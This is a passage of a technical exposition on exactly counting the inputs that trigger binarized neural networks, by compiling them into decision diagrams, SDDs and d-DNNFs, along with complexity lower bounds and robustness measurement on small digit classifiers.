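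Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, show how to find k when the neuron also has real-valued parameters. The neuron adds a bias b to the weighted sum. The normalisation layer then subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale α and adds a shift γ. The output is +1 if the result is at least 0. When α is positive, this condition becomes

a ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α).

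Since a is a whole number, k is the right-hand side rounded up. For example, with n = 5, μ = 0.6, b = 0, γ = 0.5, σ = 2 and α = 1, the right-hand side is 2.3, so the neuron fires when at least three inputs agree with their weights. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the neuron fires when enough inputs disagree with their weights. If α is 0, its output is constant. The conversion therefore removes the real-valued parameters without loss of accuracy.

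The diagram for a cardinality constraint is a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Each step down records a true literal, and each step right records a false one. The node in row i and column j therefore represents inputs with i − 1 true literals and j − 1 false ones so far, and it tests literal number i + j − 1. A path leaves the bottom of the grid after k true literals and goes to accept. A path leaves the right side after n − k + 1 false literals, when k true ones are no longer possible, and goes to reject. If a literal is a negated bit, the two edges of the node that tests it swap places.

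The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which Zhang and colleagues write as O((n − k)k). This matches the diagrams for the 30-bit alarm, which have 30 nodes at a threshold of 30 and 58 nodes at a threshold of 29. The grid is largest when k is about half of n, and for 100 inputs it has at most 2,550 nodes. Boosting has a much weaker guarantee for such neurons. If n is odd, a neuron that fires when more than half of its inputs agree has a margin of only 1/n, so the boosting bound grows as n⁶ ln n, while the grid grows as n².

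### Several neurons at once

The same idea extends to a whole network if the diagram keeps a running total for every neuron in the first layer. Suppose there are n input bits and m first-layer neurons, and every weight is +1, −1 or 0. Each total has at most n + 1 possible values, so each level of the diagram needs at most (n + 1)ᵐ nodes, one for each combination of totals.

After the last bit, the totals determine the output of every first-layer neuron, and the rest of the network depends only on those outputs. Deeper layers therefore affect only which combinations of totals lead to accept. Running the rest of the network once for each pattern of first-layer outputs, at most 2ᵐ times in all, identifies these combinations. The OBDD has at most n(n + 1)ᵐ nodes, however many layers follow. For other integer weights, the same argument holds with neuron j's factor of n + 1 replaced by Wⱼ + 1,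 where Wⱼ is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights.

For a fixed number of first-layer neurons, this bound is a polynomial in n, but its degree rises with each added neuron. With 784 input bits, the bound is 616,225 nodes per level for two neurons and nearly 10²⁹ for ten.

The method is easy to follow on a network with four input bits and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = [x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2]

h₂ = [x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2]

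output = [h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Before any bit, both totals are 0. Bit x₁ adds only to the first total, so there are two possible pairs after it, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Bits x₂ and x₃ each add to both totals. There are four pairs after x₂ and six after x₃:

| Totals after x₃ | First three bits | Output if x₄ = 0 | Output if x₄ = 1 | Rate |
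|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 010 or 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 110 or 101 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (2, 2) | 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the pair (2, 1) can still lead to an output of 1. Two nodes can reach it, one that tests x₃ after x₁x₂ = 10 and one that tests x₃ after x₁x₂ = 11. Each has a rate of (0 + ½)/2 = ¼. The node that tests x₂ after x₁ = 1 therefore also has a rate of ¼, and the one after x₁ = 0 has a rate of 0. The root's rate is then ⅛, so 2 of the 16 inputs are triggers, namely 1100 and 1010.

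The diagram has 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 13 nodes, and no level comes near the limit of 5² = 25. Five of the six pairs after x₃ always give 0, so their nodes can merge with reject. Reducing the whole diagram in this way leaves five nodes.

Larger networks have too many combinations of totals to list like this. There are four main ways to compile or count them, and all four can be tried on this small network.

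### Combining neurons gate by gate

Shi and colleagues compile each neuron into its own diagram, turn the diagrams into circuits, and connect the circuits as the neurons are connected. This works for any network of threshold neurons with binary inputs, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. Convolutional networks often have max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small region. When the values are bits, this operation is an OR gate.

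Any count applies to the compiled network, which may differ slightly from the one that was trained. Shi and colleagues train with sigmoid units, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, then replace them with threshold neurons. When Tang and colleagues made the same replacement, accuracy fell from 99.73 to 99.22 percent.

Each neuron's circuit is easy to count on its own. De Colnet and colleagues note that an OBDD can be rewritten in linear time as a d-DNNF whose AND gates all follow one vtree. But connecting the circuits usually destroys this property, because different neurons share input bits. In the four-input network, h₁ and "not h₂" each have a rate of ½. Multiplying these rates gives ¼, or 4 of 16 inputs, but the correct count is 2 because both neurons depend on x₂ and x₃.

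The combined circuit therefore has to be compiled again, this time into an SDD. The compiler starts with a trivial SDD for each input bit and works through the gates from the inputs to the output. At each gate, it applies AND, OR or NOT to the SDDs it has already built for the gate's inputs. When it reaches the output, it has an SDD for the whole network in terms of the original bits.

The AND of two OBDDs with the same order of bits is a diagram that follows both at once. Each of its nodes corresponds to a pair of nodes, one from each original diagram, so its size is at most about the product of their sizes. In the example, the diagrams for h₁ and h₂ are both grids of four nodes. Negating h₂ only swaps accept and reject, and taking the AND with h₁ gives the five-node diagram above.

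Combining two SDDs with AND also takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but Shi and colleagues point out that a long sequence of such steps can take exponential time. An intermediate SDD may be far larger than the final one, so the compiler can run out of memory even when the network has a small SDD.

### Composing one block at a time

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BDD4BNN, compiles a BNN in blocks, each consisting of a layer of neurons with its normalisation. The user first chooses a region of inputs to study, such as all images that differ from a given image in at most r bits. This condition is itself a cardinality constraint, so it has a small grid diagram. The tool then proceeds as follows:

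1. It turns every neuron in the first block into a cardinality constraint and builds its grid.
2. For each neuron, it adds a new variable for the output and builds a diagram that accepts when this variable has the correct value for the input. Combining these diagrams with AND gives the relation between the block's inputs and outputs within the chosen region.
3. It removes the input variables from a copy of this relation. What remains is the set of output patterns that the block can produce from inputs in the region.
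4. It builds the relation for the next block, but only for those patterns.
5. It joins the two relations where the outputs of one block match the inputs of the next, and removes the variables in between. It then repeats these steps for each later block.

The construction ends with a separate OBDD for each class. The network chooses a class if its score beats every other class's score. The difference between two weights of +1 or −1 is 2, 0 or −2, so each comparison of scores is again a cardinality constraint, on the inputs where the two classes have different weights. With ten classes, each class has nine such constraints. Together, the final diagrams divide the region among the classes, and counting the inputs that each diagram accepts gives the number that the network assigns to that class.

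In the four-input network, suppose the region consists of 1100 and the four inputs that differ from it in one bit. The first block then produces every pattern of h₁ and h₂ except h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1, so the next block can ignore that pattern. The count is 1 of 5, so flipping any single bit of 1100 changes the output. To extend the region to two flipped bits, the tool processes only the six new inputs and ORs the result with the earlier diagram. One of the new inputs, 1010, adds to the count, which becomes 2 of 11.

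Restricting each block to the patterns that can reach it made construction much faster in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary tests. Splitting a block's neurons into two halves, combining each half separately and then joining the results was about twice as fast as adding one neuron at a time. The number of operations grows only modestly with the size of the network, so the computation required depends mainly on how large the diagrams become. Zhang and colleagues find that this depends more on the number of neurons per layer than on the number of layers. The (n + 1)ᵐ bound follows the same pattern, with the width of the first layer in the exponent and no term for depth.

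### Writing the network as a formula

Another approach is to describe the network as a logical formula and analyse that formula with a general-purpose tool. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) describe their encoding as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. They used it to check properties with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Baluta and colleagues adapted such encodings to counting, but used an approximate counter.

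Most of these tools take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each of them an OR of literals. In the four-input network, h₁ is 1 exactly when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. Six clauses express this: three require h₁ to be 1 if two of its inputs are 1, and three require it to be 0 if two of them are 0. Another six clauses define h₂, and two more require h₁ to be 1 and h₂ to be 0. The formula has 14 clauses and six variables. Each input determines h₁ and h₂, so the formula has one solution for each input that triggers the behaviour, two in total.

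Larger neurons need extra variables. Writing "at least 50 of these 100 literals are true" directly as clauses over the inputs takes about 10²⁹ clauses. With an extra variable for the value of each node in the neuron's grid, a few clauses per node are enough.

The extra variables can make a formula that is correct for a SAT solver give the wrong count. Suppose we want to count the inputs on which the four-input network outputs 0, which requires that h₁ is 0 or h₂ is 1. To test whether such an input exists, the formula only needs to force h₁ to 1 when its sum reaches 2, and h₂ to 0 when its sum is below its threshold. The other six clauses are unnecessary for this test. But without them, the input 0011 leaves both h₁ and h₂ free, and three of their four settings satisfy the requirement, so a counter would count this input three times. Baluta and colleagues avoid such errors by counting solutions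 projected onto chosen variables, so solutions that differ only in the other variables count once.

Darwiche's *On the tractable counting of theory models* gives an algorithm for compiling a CNF formula into a d-DNNF. The algorithm repeatedly divides the clauses into two groups and considers every setting of the variables the groups share. Once those variables are fixed, the groups share no variables, so an AND gate can join them. Different settings exclude each other, so an OR gate can join the cases. The algorithm also stores the result for each group and reuses it whenever the settings that matter to that group recur.

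In the example, with h₁ fixed at 1 and h₂ at 0, the clauses for the two neurons share only x₂ and x₃. If x₂ and x₃ are both 0, h₁ can't be 1, and if they are both 1, h₂ can't be 0. In the other two cases, x₁ must be 1 and x₄ must be 0. The result is an OR of these two cases, each with a rate of 1/16, so the total is again ⅛. With s shared variables there may be 2ˢ cases, so the method works best when the formula divides into groups that share few variables. In a fully connected layer, every neuron is connected to every input, so dividing the neurons into two groups leaves all the inputs shared.

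Exact model counters do much the same work as compilers but don't necessarily keep the resulting circuit. *Lower Bounds for Exact Model Counting and Applications in Probabilistic Databases* (2013) reports that all the exact counting methods its authors knew of could be converted into compilers without significantly increasing running time. The compiled circuit is a decision-DNNF, which is like an FBDD but can also split a problem into parts with no shared variables. A user can therefore run a counter to get a single number, or keep the circuit to answer many questions.

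Compiling to a d-DNNF is often faster than compiling to a more structured form, such as an OBDD or SDD. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) reports that, in tests on formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, substantially more compiled into d-DNNFs than into either of the other forms, and in much less time. Those formulas did not come from neural networks, so the advantage may be different for networks. However, *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that d4, an exact d-DNNF compiler, doesn't make all AND gates follow one vtree, which makes its circuits harder to combine with others. An SDD or OBDD is therefore more convenient for comparing two networks or adding a new condition later.

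According to Zhang and colleagues, writing the formula takes polynomial time, but each count may require a lot of computation. Their own method builds an OBDD, which is computationally demanding, but later questions can usually be answered quickly. Some tools, such as the approximate counter in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), avoid the extra variables by handling a BNN's constraints directly.

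### Learning the diagram from queries

In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi instead adapted an algorithm that learns an unknown function through two kinds of query. For a membership query, the algorithm runs the network on one input to get its output. For an equivalence query, a SAT solver searches the chosen region for an input on which the network and a proposed OBDD differ. If there is none, the diagram is correct for that region. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to improve the diagram.

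For the four-input network, the algorithm might start with a diagram that rejects everything. The solver could then return the counterexample 1100, on which the network outputs 1. A membership query on 0100 returns 0. These inputs differ only in x₁, so the diagram must distinguish inputs that begin with 0 from those that begin with 1. In general, each counterexample reveals two beginnings that the diagram has wrongly merged, and the algorithm adds a node to separate them.

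According to Zhang and colleagues, this takes s equivalence queries and 6s² + s log n membership queries, where s is the number of nodes in the final diagram and n is the number of input bits. A diagram with 1,000 nodes over 100 bits would take 1,000 equivalence queries and about six million runs of the network. The runs are fast, but an equivalence query can be very slow because it must rule out a disagreement anywhere in the region.

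Learning grows the diagram towards its final size, which avoids the large intermediate diagrams that can make gate-by-gate compilation fail. But it makes little use of the network's structure, and Zhang and colleagues report that it had only worked for very small networks, such as one with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. Learning also becomes impractical when even the smallest OBDD is large, because the number of membership queries grows with the square of the diagram's size.

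## Why does the compiled form become so large?

Compilation can fail because no small compiled form exists, in which case unlimited computing time would not help, or because finding a small form takes too long. For example, the smallest OBDD for a formula without solutions is a single reject node, but before a compiler can output that node, it has to establish that none of the 2ⁿ inputs satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Showing that diagrams have to be large therefore requires a separate proof, because it doesn't follow from the difficulty of counting.

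### How hard it is to compute the count

Counting the inputs that make a single threshold neuron fire is #P-complete because a neuron can encode a knapsack problem. Given whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ and a limit k, the problem is to count the subsets that add up to at most k. Barceló and colleagues build a neuron with weights s₁, …, sₙ and a threshold of k + 1. It fires on exactly the subsets that exceed the limit, so the number of subsets that fit is 2ⁿ minus the number that make it fire. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a limit of 8, the neuron fires when the total is at least 9. Three of the eight subsets reach 9, so five fit.

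Knapsack counting is hard because it can be used to count the subsets that add up to an exact total, which is a standard #P-complete problem. In the example, lowering the limit from 8 to 7 reduces the number of subsets that fit from five to four, so exactly one subset, 3 and 5, adds up to 8.

The hard cases need weights with many digits. Barceló and colleagues count inputs for whole-number weights with a table much like the running-total table from the previous section. This is fast when the weights are small, but a 20-digit limit would need about 10²⁰ columns.

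For networks with several layers, counting stays #P-complete even if all the weights are small. Barceló and colleagues prove this by building logical gates from ReLU units. For an input x of 0 or 1, the unit relu(1 − x) computes "not x". The AND of k bits is relu(x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)), which is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. OR can be built from these two. This construction turns any logical circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time, with weights of 1 and −1 on its gates. A fast counter for such networks would therefore solve #SAT.

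A network with one hidden layer can represent any formula in conjunctive normal form. A clause such as "p or q or not r" fails only when p and q are 0 and r is 1, and the unit relu(r − p − q) equals 1 in exactly that case and 0 otherwise. The network has one such unit per clause and a final threshold neuron that fires exactly when all of them are 0. A formula with m clauses therefore becomes a network of m + 1 units, and the number of inputs that make the final neuron fire is the number of solutions to the formula. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting solutions is #P-complete even when every clause consists of two variables without negations. So the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer, weights of 0, 1 and −1, and hidden units that each depend on only two inputs.

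### Why an order can force a diagram to be large

We can prove that an OBDD must be large by counting its subfunctions. A subfunction is the function of the remaining bits that is left after the first k bits in the diagram's order are set. If two settings of those k bits lead to the same node, they must have the same subfunction, because the output from that node depends only on the remaining bits. The diagram therefore has at least as many nodes, including accept and reject, as there are different subfunctions after k bits.

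A simple network shows how strongly this number can depend on the order. It has 2n input bits, x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, and n hidden threshold neurons. Hidden neuron i fires when xᵢ and yᵢ are both 1, and the output neuron fires when at least one hidden neuron does. The network computes

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ).

When the variables are ordered x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the diagram needs only two nodes per pair. If xᵢ is 0, it moves on to the next pair. If xᵢ is 1, it tests yᵢ and either accepts or moves on. It needs no extra nodes to record the results of earlier pairs, because any success among them would already have led to accept.

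If the diagram tests all the x bits before any y bit, each setting of the x bits must lead to a different node. Suppose two settings differ at xᵢ. Setting yᵢ to 1 and every other y bit to 0 makes the network output 1 for the setting with xᵢ = 1 and 0 for the other. All 2ⁿ settings therefore have different subfunctions. The smallest diagram in this order has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 inner nodes, compared with 2n in the good order. For 30 pairs, that is about 2.1 billion nodes instead of 60.

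The count for this network is 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ, because each pair has three settings that don't make its hidden neuron fire. A diagram can therefore be huge because of a bad variable order, even when the function's triggering inputs are easy to count.

A single neuron can be just as sensitive to the order. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994), in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, give the example of a threshold neuron that compares two n-bit numbers. Its weights are the place values of the bits, positive for one number and negative for the other. The OBDD grows linearly with n if it reads matching bits of the two numbers together, but exponentially if it reads all of one number first.

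A single neuron can reach the general upper limit of about 2^(n/2) nodes in one level of the diagram. Suppose its n inputs form two numbers of n/2 bits each, and it fires if their sum is at least 2^(n/2) − 1. If the diagram reads all of one number before the other, each of the first number's 2^(n/2) possible values needs its own node, because each requires a different minimum from the second number. If the diagram instead alternates between the two numbers, reading matching bits together, the number of nodes per level stays below a fixed limit however large n is.

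*Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* (Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima, 1996) shows that ranking a neuron's weights by size does not provide enough information to find a good variable order. According to *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima), reversing the order changes the size of a neuron's diagram by at most n − 1 nodes, and moving one variable further down the order at most doubles it.

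### Multiplication is large in every order

Some functions have no good order, and the best-known example is the middle bit of integer multiplication. The product of two n-bit numbers has up to 2n bits, and the middle bit is the one with place value 2ⁿ⁻¹. For 3-bit numbers this is the fours bit, which is 1 for 2 × 3 = 6 (110 in binary) and 0 for 3 × 3 = 9 (1001). Wegener and Woelfel, in *New Results on the Complexity of the Middle Bit of Multiplication*, call it the hardest bit of the product.

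Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that every OBDD for this bit has at least 2^(n/8) nodes, whatever its order. The exponent comes from a version of the subfunction argument:

1. Set all but two bits of one factor to 0. The product is then the sum of two shifted copies of the other factor, x, and the middle bit depends on the carries in this addition.
2. Stop the diagram when it has read half the bits of x. Consider all the pairs made up of one bit from the lower half of x and one from the upper half. In at least n²/8 of these pairs, the diagram has read one bit but not the other.
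3. Each pair lines up in the addition for only one of the n − 1 possible distances between the two copies. Some distance must therefore line up more than n/8 of the separated pairs.
4. With that distance, the diagram has to add two numbers after reading only one bit from each of these pairs. As with the comparison of two numbers in a bad order, it needs a different node for each setting of the bits it has read.

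The order determines which distance to use, but some distance always works. In *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, Woelfel (2000) raised the lower bound to 2^(n/2)/96. For two 64-bit numbers, Bryant's bound is only 256 nodes, while Woelfel's is about 45 million. For 128-bit numbers, Woelfel's bound is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷.

A fairly small threshold network can compute the same bit. The bits of each factor are numbered from 0. The first layer has a neuron for each product xᵢyⱼ with i + j at most n − 1, since products with higher place values can't affect the middle bit. Let S be the sum of these products, each multiplied by its place value 2^(i+j). The middle bit is 1 exactly when S / 2ⁿ⁻¹, rounded down, is odd. In the second layer, neuron t fires when S is at least t × 2ⁿ⁻¹, for t from 1 to 2n − 2. The output neuron adds the second layer's outputs with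 alternating signs, starting with plus, which gives 1 if the number of firing neurons is odd and 0 if even.

For 64-bit factors, this network has 128 inputs and 2,207 neurons in three layers, but each of its OBDDs has at least 45 million nodes. Some of its weights are as large as 2⁶³. Converting an ordinary multiplication circuit gate by gate into ReLU units avoids large weights but requires more layers.

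A diagram can still be exponentially large when different paths may test the variables in different orders. Bollig and Woelfel (2001) prove an exponential lower bound on the size of such diagrams, called FBDDs, in *A read-once branching program lower bound of Ω(2^(n/4)) for integer multiplication*. In their work on verifying multiplication circuits, Beame and Liew note that similar bounds hold for branching programs of limited length, although CNF formulas can represent multipliers efficiently. A function with a small formula or network therefore may not have a small diagram.

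### One neuron can be enough

Some single neurons also have large diagrams in every order. Hosaka and colleagues arrange k² input bits in a square grid. The bit in row i and column j has weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1). In binary, this weight has one 1 in its lower k digits, marking the row, and one in its upper k digits, marking the column. The threshold is half the sum of all the weights. They prove that in every order, some level of the diagram has at least 2^(k/2) nodes, which is 2^(√N/2) for a neuron with N inputs.

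The result spread slowly, partly because different fields have different names for threshold functions. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) reports that constraint-solving researchers had not known about it, and gives a new proof. By then, Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima had proved a stronger bound, in which the exponent grows as N^(1−ε) instead of √N, for a constant ε.

These bounds apply only to OBDDs, but de Colnet (2021), in *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, showed that even DNNFs, a more succinct form, can be exponentially large for a single neuron. DNNFs are at least as succinct as all the decision diagrams and circuits described earlier that allow fast counting, so none of those can represent his neurons compactly either. He uses the same grid of weights as Hosaka and colleagues, but with k rows and k columns and a threshold of 2^(2k)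 − 1.

The smallest interesting case has four inputs and a threshold of 15:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 (0101) | 9 (1001) |
| Row 2 | 6 (0110) | 10 (1010) |

If an input selects one cell in each row and each column, every binary digit receives exactly one 1, so the total is 15. There are two such inputs here, 5 + 10 and 9 + 6. In a k-by-k grid there are k! of them, one for each permutation of the columns.

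The proof uses functions called rectangles. A rectangle divides the variables into two groups and accepts an input if each group satisfies its own condition. By an earlier theorem, any DNNF with s gates is equivalent to an OR of at most s rectangles whose groups each contain between one third and two thirds of the variables. A function that needs many such rectangles therefore needs a large DNNF.

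Suppose a rectangle in the four-input example has the two rows as its groups and accepts both 5 + 10 and 9 + 6. Its conditions apply to each row separately, so it must also accept 5 from row 1 with 6 from row 2. The neuron does not fire on that total of 11, so no rectangle with these groups can cover both inputs.

In a larger grid, a rectangle that accepts two permutations also accepts both mixtures of them. The totals of the two mixtures add up to twice the threshold, and neither total can be below the threshold, so both must equal it. De Colnet shows digit by digit that the mixtures must then be permutations too, which limits each rectangle to a tiny share of the k! permutations. He concludes that a DNNF needs at least about 2^(0.2k) gates, or about 2^(0.2√N) for N = k² inputs.

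Both bounds are small for a small image. With 784 inputs, k is 28, and the bound for OBDDs is 2¹⁴, or 16,384 nodes. The corresponding number in de Colnet's proof, before he simplifies it, is about 10⁵. But for a million inputs, the OBDD bound is 2⁵⁰⁰ and the DNNF bound is about 2²⁰⁰. The hard neurons also have very large weights, up to about 2⁵⁵ for 784 inputs. Neurons with small whole-number weights always have small OBDDs, so a single neuron can cause this problem only if its weights are precise.

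### How much precision a neuron needs

Precise weights do not always matter. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* gives the example of two conditions on three bits:

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5

30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007

The same five inputs satisfy both conditions, so for a given order both have the same smallest OBDD.

Shi and colleagues measured how the precision of the weights affects neurons trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. Each neuron had 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16-by-16 black-and-white image. They trained ten neurons from different random starting points, cut the weights to a fixed number of decimal digits, and compiled the neurons into OBDDs. Average accuracy on the test images was about 97.8 percent with one decimal digit and 98.6 percent with two. The number of OBDD nodes grew exponentially with the number of decimal digits, and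 at five the compiler ran out of memory on all ten neurons. Tests on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits gave similar results.

For this task, most of the precision that made compilation impossible added little to accuracy. It may still have affected the count, because test accuracy is measured on a few ordinary images, while the count covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible ones. Rounding can add or remove rare triggers that no test image reveals. This matters only if the neuron in use is the original rather than the rounded one.

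The method ran out of memory at five digits, but these neurons may still have a small diagram. At that precision the running-total table can have up to about 6.6 billion nodes, so the method can fail by creating too many nodes before merging them. A better order or a more succinct form might have helped.

### A network that can evaluate any formula

The lower bounds so far concern particular functions and forms. A more general argument applies to any form that allows fast counting with some inputs fixed, including forms not yet invented. It uses a network that takes a description of a formula and an assignment of values to the formula's variables, and outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. A logical circuit of polynomial size can check this, and the construction by Barceló and colleagues turns that circuit into a network.

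For formulas whose clauses each consist of two variables without negations, such a network is very simple. For every pair of variables xᵢ and xⱼ, it has a switch eᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the formula contains the clause "xᵢ or xⱼ". The hidden neuron

[eᵢⱼ − xᵢ − xⱼ ≥ 1]

fires only if the clause is present and both variables are 0. The output neuron fires if no hidden neuron does. For 100 variables, the network has 4,950 switches, 5,050 inputs in total and 4,951 neurons, and all its weights are 1 or −1.

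Suppose this network could be compiled into a small d-DNNF. We could then count the solutions of any chosen formula by setting each switch to 0 or 1 and adding up the rates as usual. The same d-DNNF would work for every formula of this kind with 100 variables, so the argument holds however long the compilation takes. If d-DNNFs of polynomial size existed for every number of variables, this #P-complete problem would have circuits of polynomial size, and so would #SAT.

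Few researchers believe that such circuits exist. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that polynomial-size circuits for SAT alone would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger complexity classes that most researchers believe to be infinite. Unlike the bounds for multiplication, this argument depends on an unproven but very widely held assumption. It also links the two reasons for failure, because here the difficulty of counting implies that no small compiled form exists.

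Any OBDD for the same network is exponentially large, even without any assumption. Fixing some of a function's input bits never makes its smallest OBDD larger, so the network's OBDD must be at least as large as the smallest OBDD of any formula the network can evaluate. De Colnet, Laarman and Lee (2026), in *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD*, cite proofs that some formulas of this simple kind require exponentially large OBDDs.

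Broadrick and colleagues prove a related result about running time. If #P-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, each gives rise to a function that is easy to evaluate but hard to count with some inputs fixed.

### Where typical formulas become large

These worst-case networks don't show how large the diagram becomes for ordinary ones. The upper bound from the previous section, (n + 1)ᵐ nodes per level for n input bits and m first-layer neurons, gives little guidance. With 784 input bits, the bound exceeds the number of possible images at 82 neurons and is uninformative from there on. With 100 neurons it is about 10²⁸⁹. The actual diagram may still be small even when the bound is large, as in the network of 30 pairs, which needs only 60 nodes.

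Almost all Boolean functions have exponentially large OBDDs, because there are too few small ones to represent the rest. But this has little bearing on neural networks, which can compute only a tiny share of all functions. A network with a million 8-bit weights and a fixed layout can compute at most 2^(8,000,000) functions, whereas there are 2^(2^784) Boolean functions of 784 bits.

Random formulas are a closer comparison, because they have short descriptions as networks do. De Colnet, Laarman and Lee study random 2-CNF formulas, in which every clause has two literals. They choose the clauses at random and vary the ratio of clauses to variables. As the number of variables n grows, almost all formulas behave as follows:

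| Clauses per variable | Structure of a typical formula | Smallest OBDD |
|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | Connected groups of variables contain at most one cycle | Polynomial in n |
| Between ½ and 1 | Many variables are connected in complicated ways | At least exp(n^d), for some constant d > 0 |
| More than 1 | The formula has no solutions | One node |

The structure is a graph that joins two variables if they occur in the same clause. When the ratio of clauses to variables is below ½, this graph is close to a collection of trees, so a diagram can process it piece by piece and needs to store little information. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a collection of trees. Above ½, it jumps from at most 2 to a number proportional to n, the number of variables.

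High treewidth leads to large diagrams through the subfunction argument. Under any variable order, there is then a point where many clauses connect a variable the diagram has already read to one it has not, and no two of these clauses share a variable. Suppose three of them are "x₁ or x₄", "x₂ or x₅" and "x₃ or x₆", and the diagram has read x₁, x₂ and x₃. If x₁ is 0, then x₄ must be 1, but if x₁ is 1, x₄ may still be free. The same holds for the other two clauses, so the eight settings of the first three variables need eight different nodes. The formula's other clauses could rule out many of these settings, and most of the proof shows that enough of them remain.

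Above a ratio of 1, the additional clauses contradict each other and the diagram shrinks to a single reject node. If no clause contains a negation, the clauses cannot contradict each other, because setting every variable to 1 satisfies them all. Such formulas have no second threshold, and their OBDDs typically remain exponentially large at every fixed ratio above ½.

Each 2-CNF formula corresponds to a network with one hidden unit per clause. A random network of this kind with n inputs therefore almost always has a small OBDD if it has 0.4n hidden units, and almost never does if it has 0.6n. Deciding whether any input triggers the network is easy in both cases, because 2-CNF satisfiability can be tested in polynomial time. The theorem describes what happens as n grows and does not give the constants, so it can't predict the size of a diagram for, say, 784 inputs. It also doesn't cover trained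 networks, whose connections are not random and whose neurons usually have many more than two inputs.

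## Which networks have been counted exactly, and what kept them small?

Researchers have counted inputs exactly for only a few trained networks, all of them small image classifiers. Some counts cover every possible input, but most cover only a neighbourhood of one image, meaning all images that differ from it in at most r pixels. A neighbourhood count excludes inputs further away, so it can't give the behaviour's rate over the whole input space.

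### A network with five hidden neurons

*Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) presents a method that learns an OBDD for a chosen region. The OBDD gives the number of counterexamples to a property, their probability, and the features they share. Zhang and colleagues report that the method took 403 seconds on a network with 64 input bits, five hidden neurons and two outputs, for a neighbourhood with r = 6.

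That neighbourhood contains 83,278,001 inputs. One processor core can run such a small binarized network about a million times a second, so trying every input would take less than a minute and a half. For a single count, that would have been faster than using the diagram, though the diagram can answer further questions without running the network again.

### All 2²⁵⁶ images of handwritten digits

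Shi and colleagues compiled networks over a far larger input space. Their networks classify 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible inputs. One network, with a test accuracy of 98.74 percent, has an SDD of 5,900 nodes that covers every possible image, including the vast majority that look like random noise.

Shi and colleagues used such compiled forms to measure robustness, the smallest number of pixels in an image that must change to change the network's decision. They averaged this number over all 2²⁵⁶ images for two networks trained on the same data. The networks had similar accuracy, 98.18 and 96.93 percent, but their average robustness differed threefold, at 11.77 and 3.62 pixels respectively.

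Repeated counting gives this average without visiting the images one by one. Let Nₖ be the number of inputs whose decision stays the same under every change of up to k bits. An input with robustness d belongs to the sets behind N₀, N₁, …, N_{d−1}, so it adds exactly d to the sum of all these numbers. The average robustness is therefore

(N₀ + N₁ + N₂ + …) / 2ⁿ.

The compiled network is a diagram of the inputs with output 1. Those that survive any single-bit change can be found by copying the diagram once for each input bit, swapping that bit's two edges in the copy, and combining all the copies with the original using AND. An input remains only if it and all its one-bit neighbours have output 1. Repeating this on the result gives the inputs that survive two changes, and so on until the set is empty. The inputs with output 0 go through the same procedure, and the two counts at each step add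 up to Nₖ.

The three-input neuron from earlier has the triggers 100, 010, 110 and 111. The only trigger whose neighbours are all triggers is 110, and the only non-trigger whose neighbours are all non-triggers is 001. So N₀ is 8, N₁ is 2 and N₂ is 0, and the average robustness is 10/8 = 1.25. For 256 pixels, each step combines 257 diagrams for each output value, and the resulting diagrams may grow from step to step.

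A network's average robustness over all images also depends on how evenly it divides them between its two answers. A theorem Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 implies that a function of 256 bits with equally many 0 and 1 outputs has an average robustness of at most about 7. It also implies that the network can average 11.77 only if it gives the same answer to at least 88 percent of all images. Part of its high score may therefore come from giving one answer to most of the noise, which would not make it more reliable on digits.

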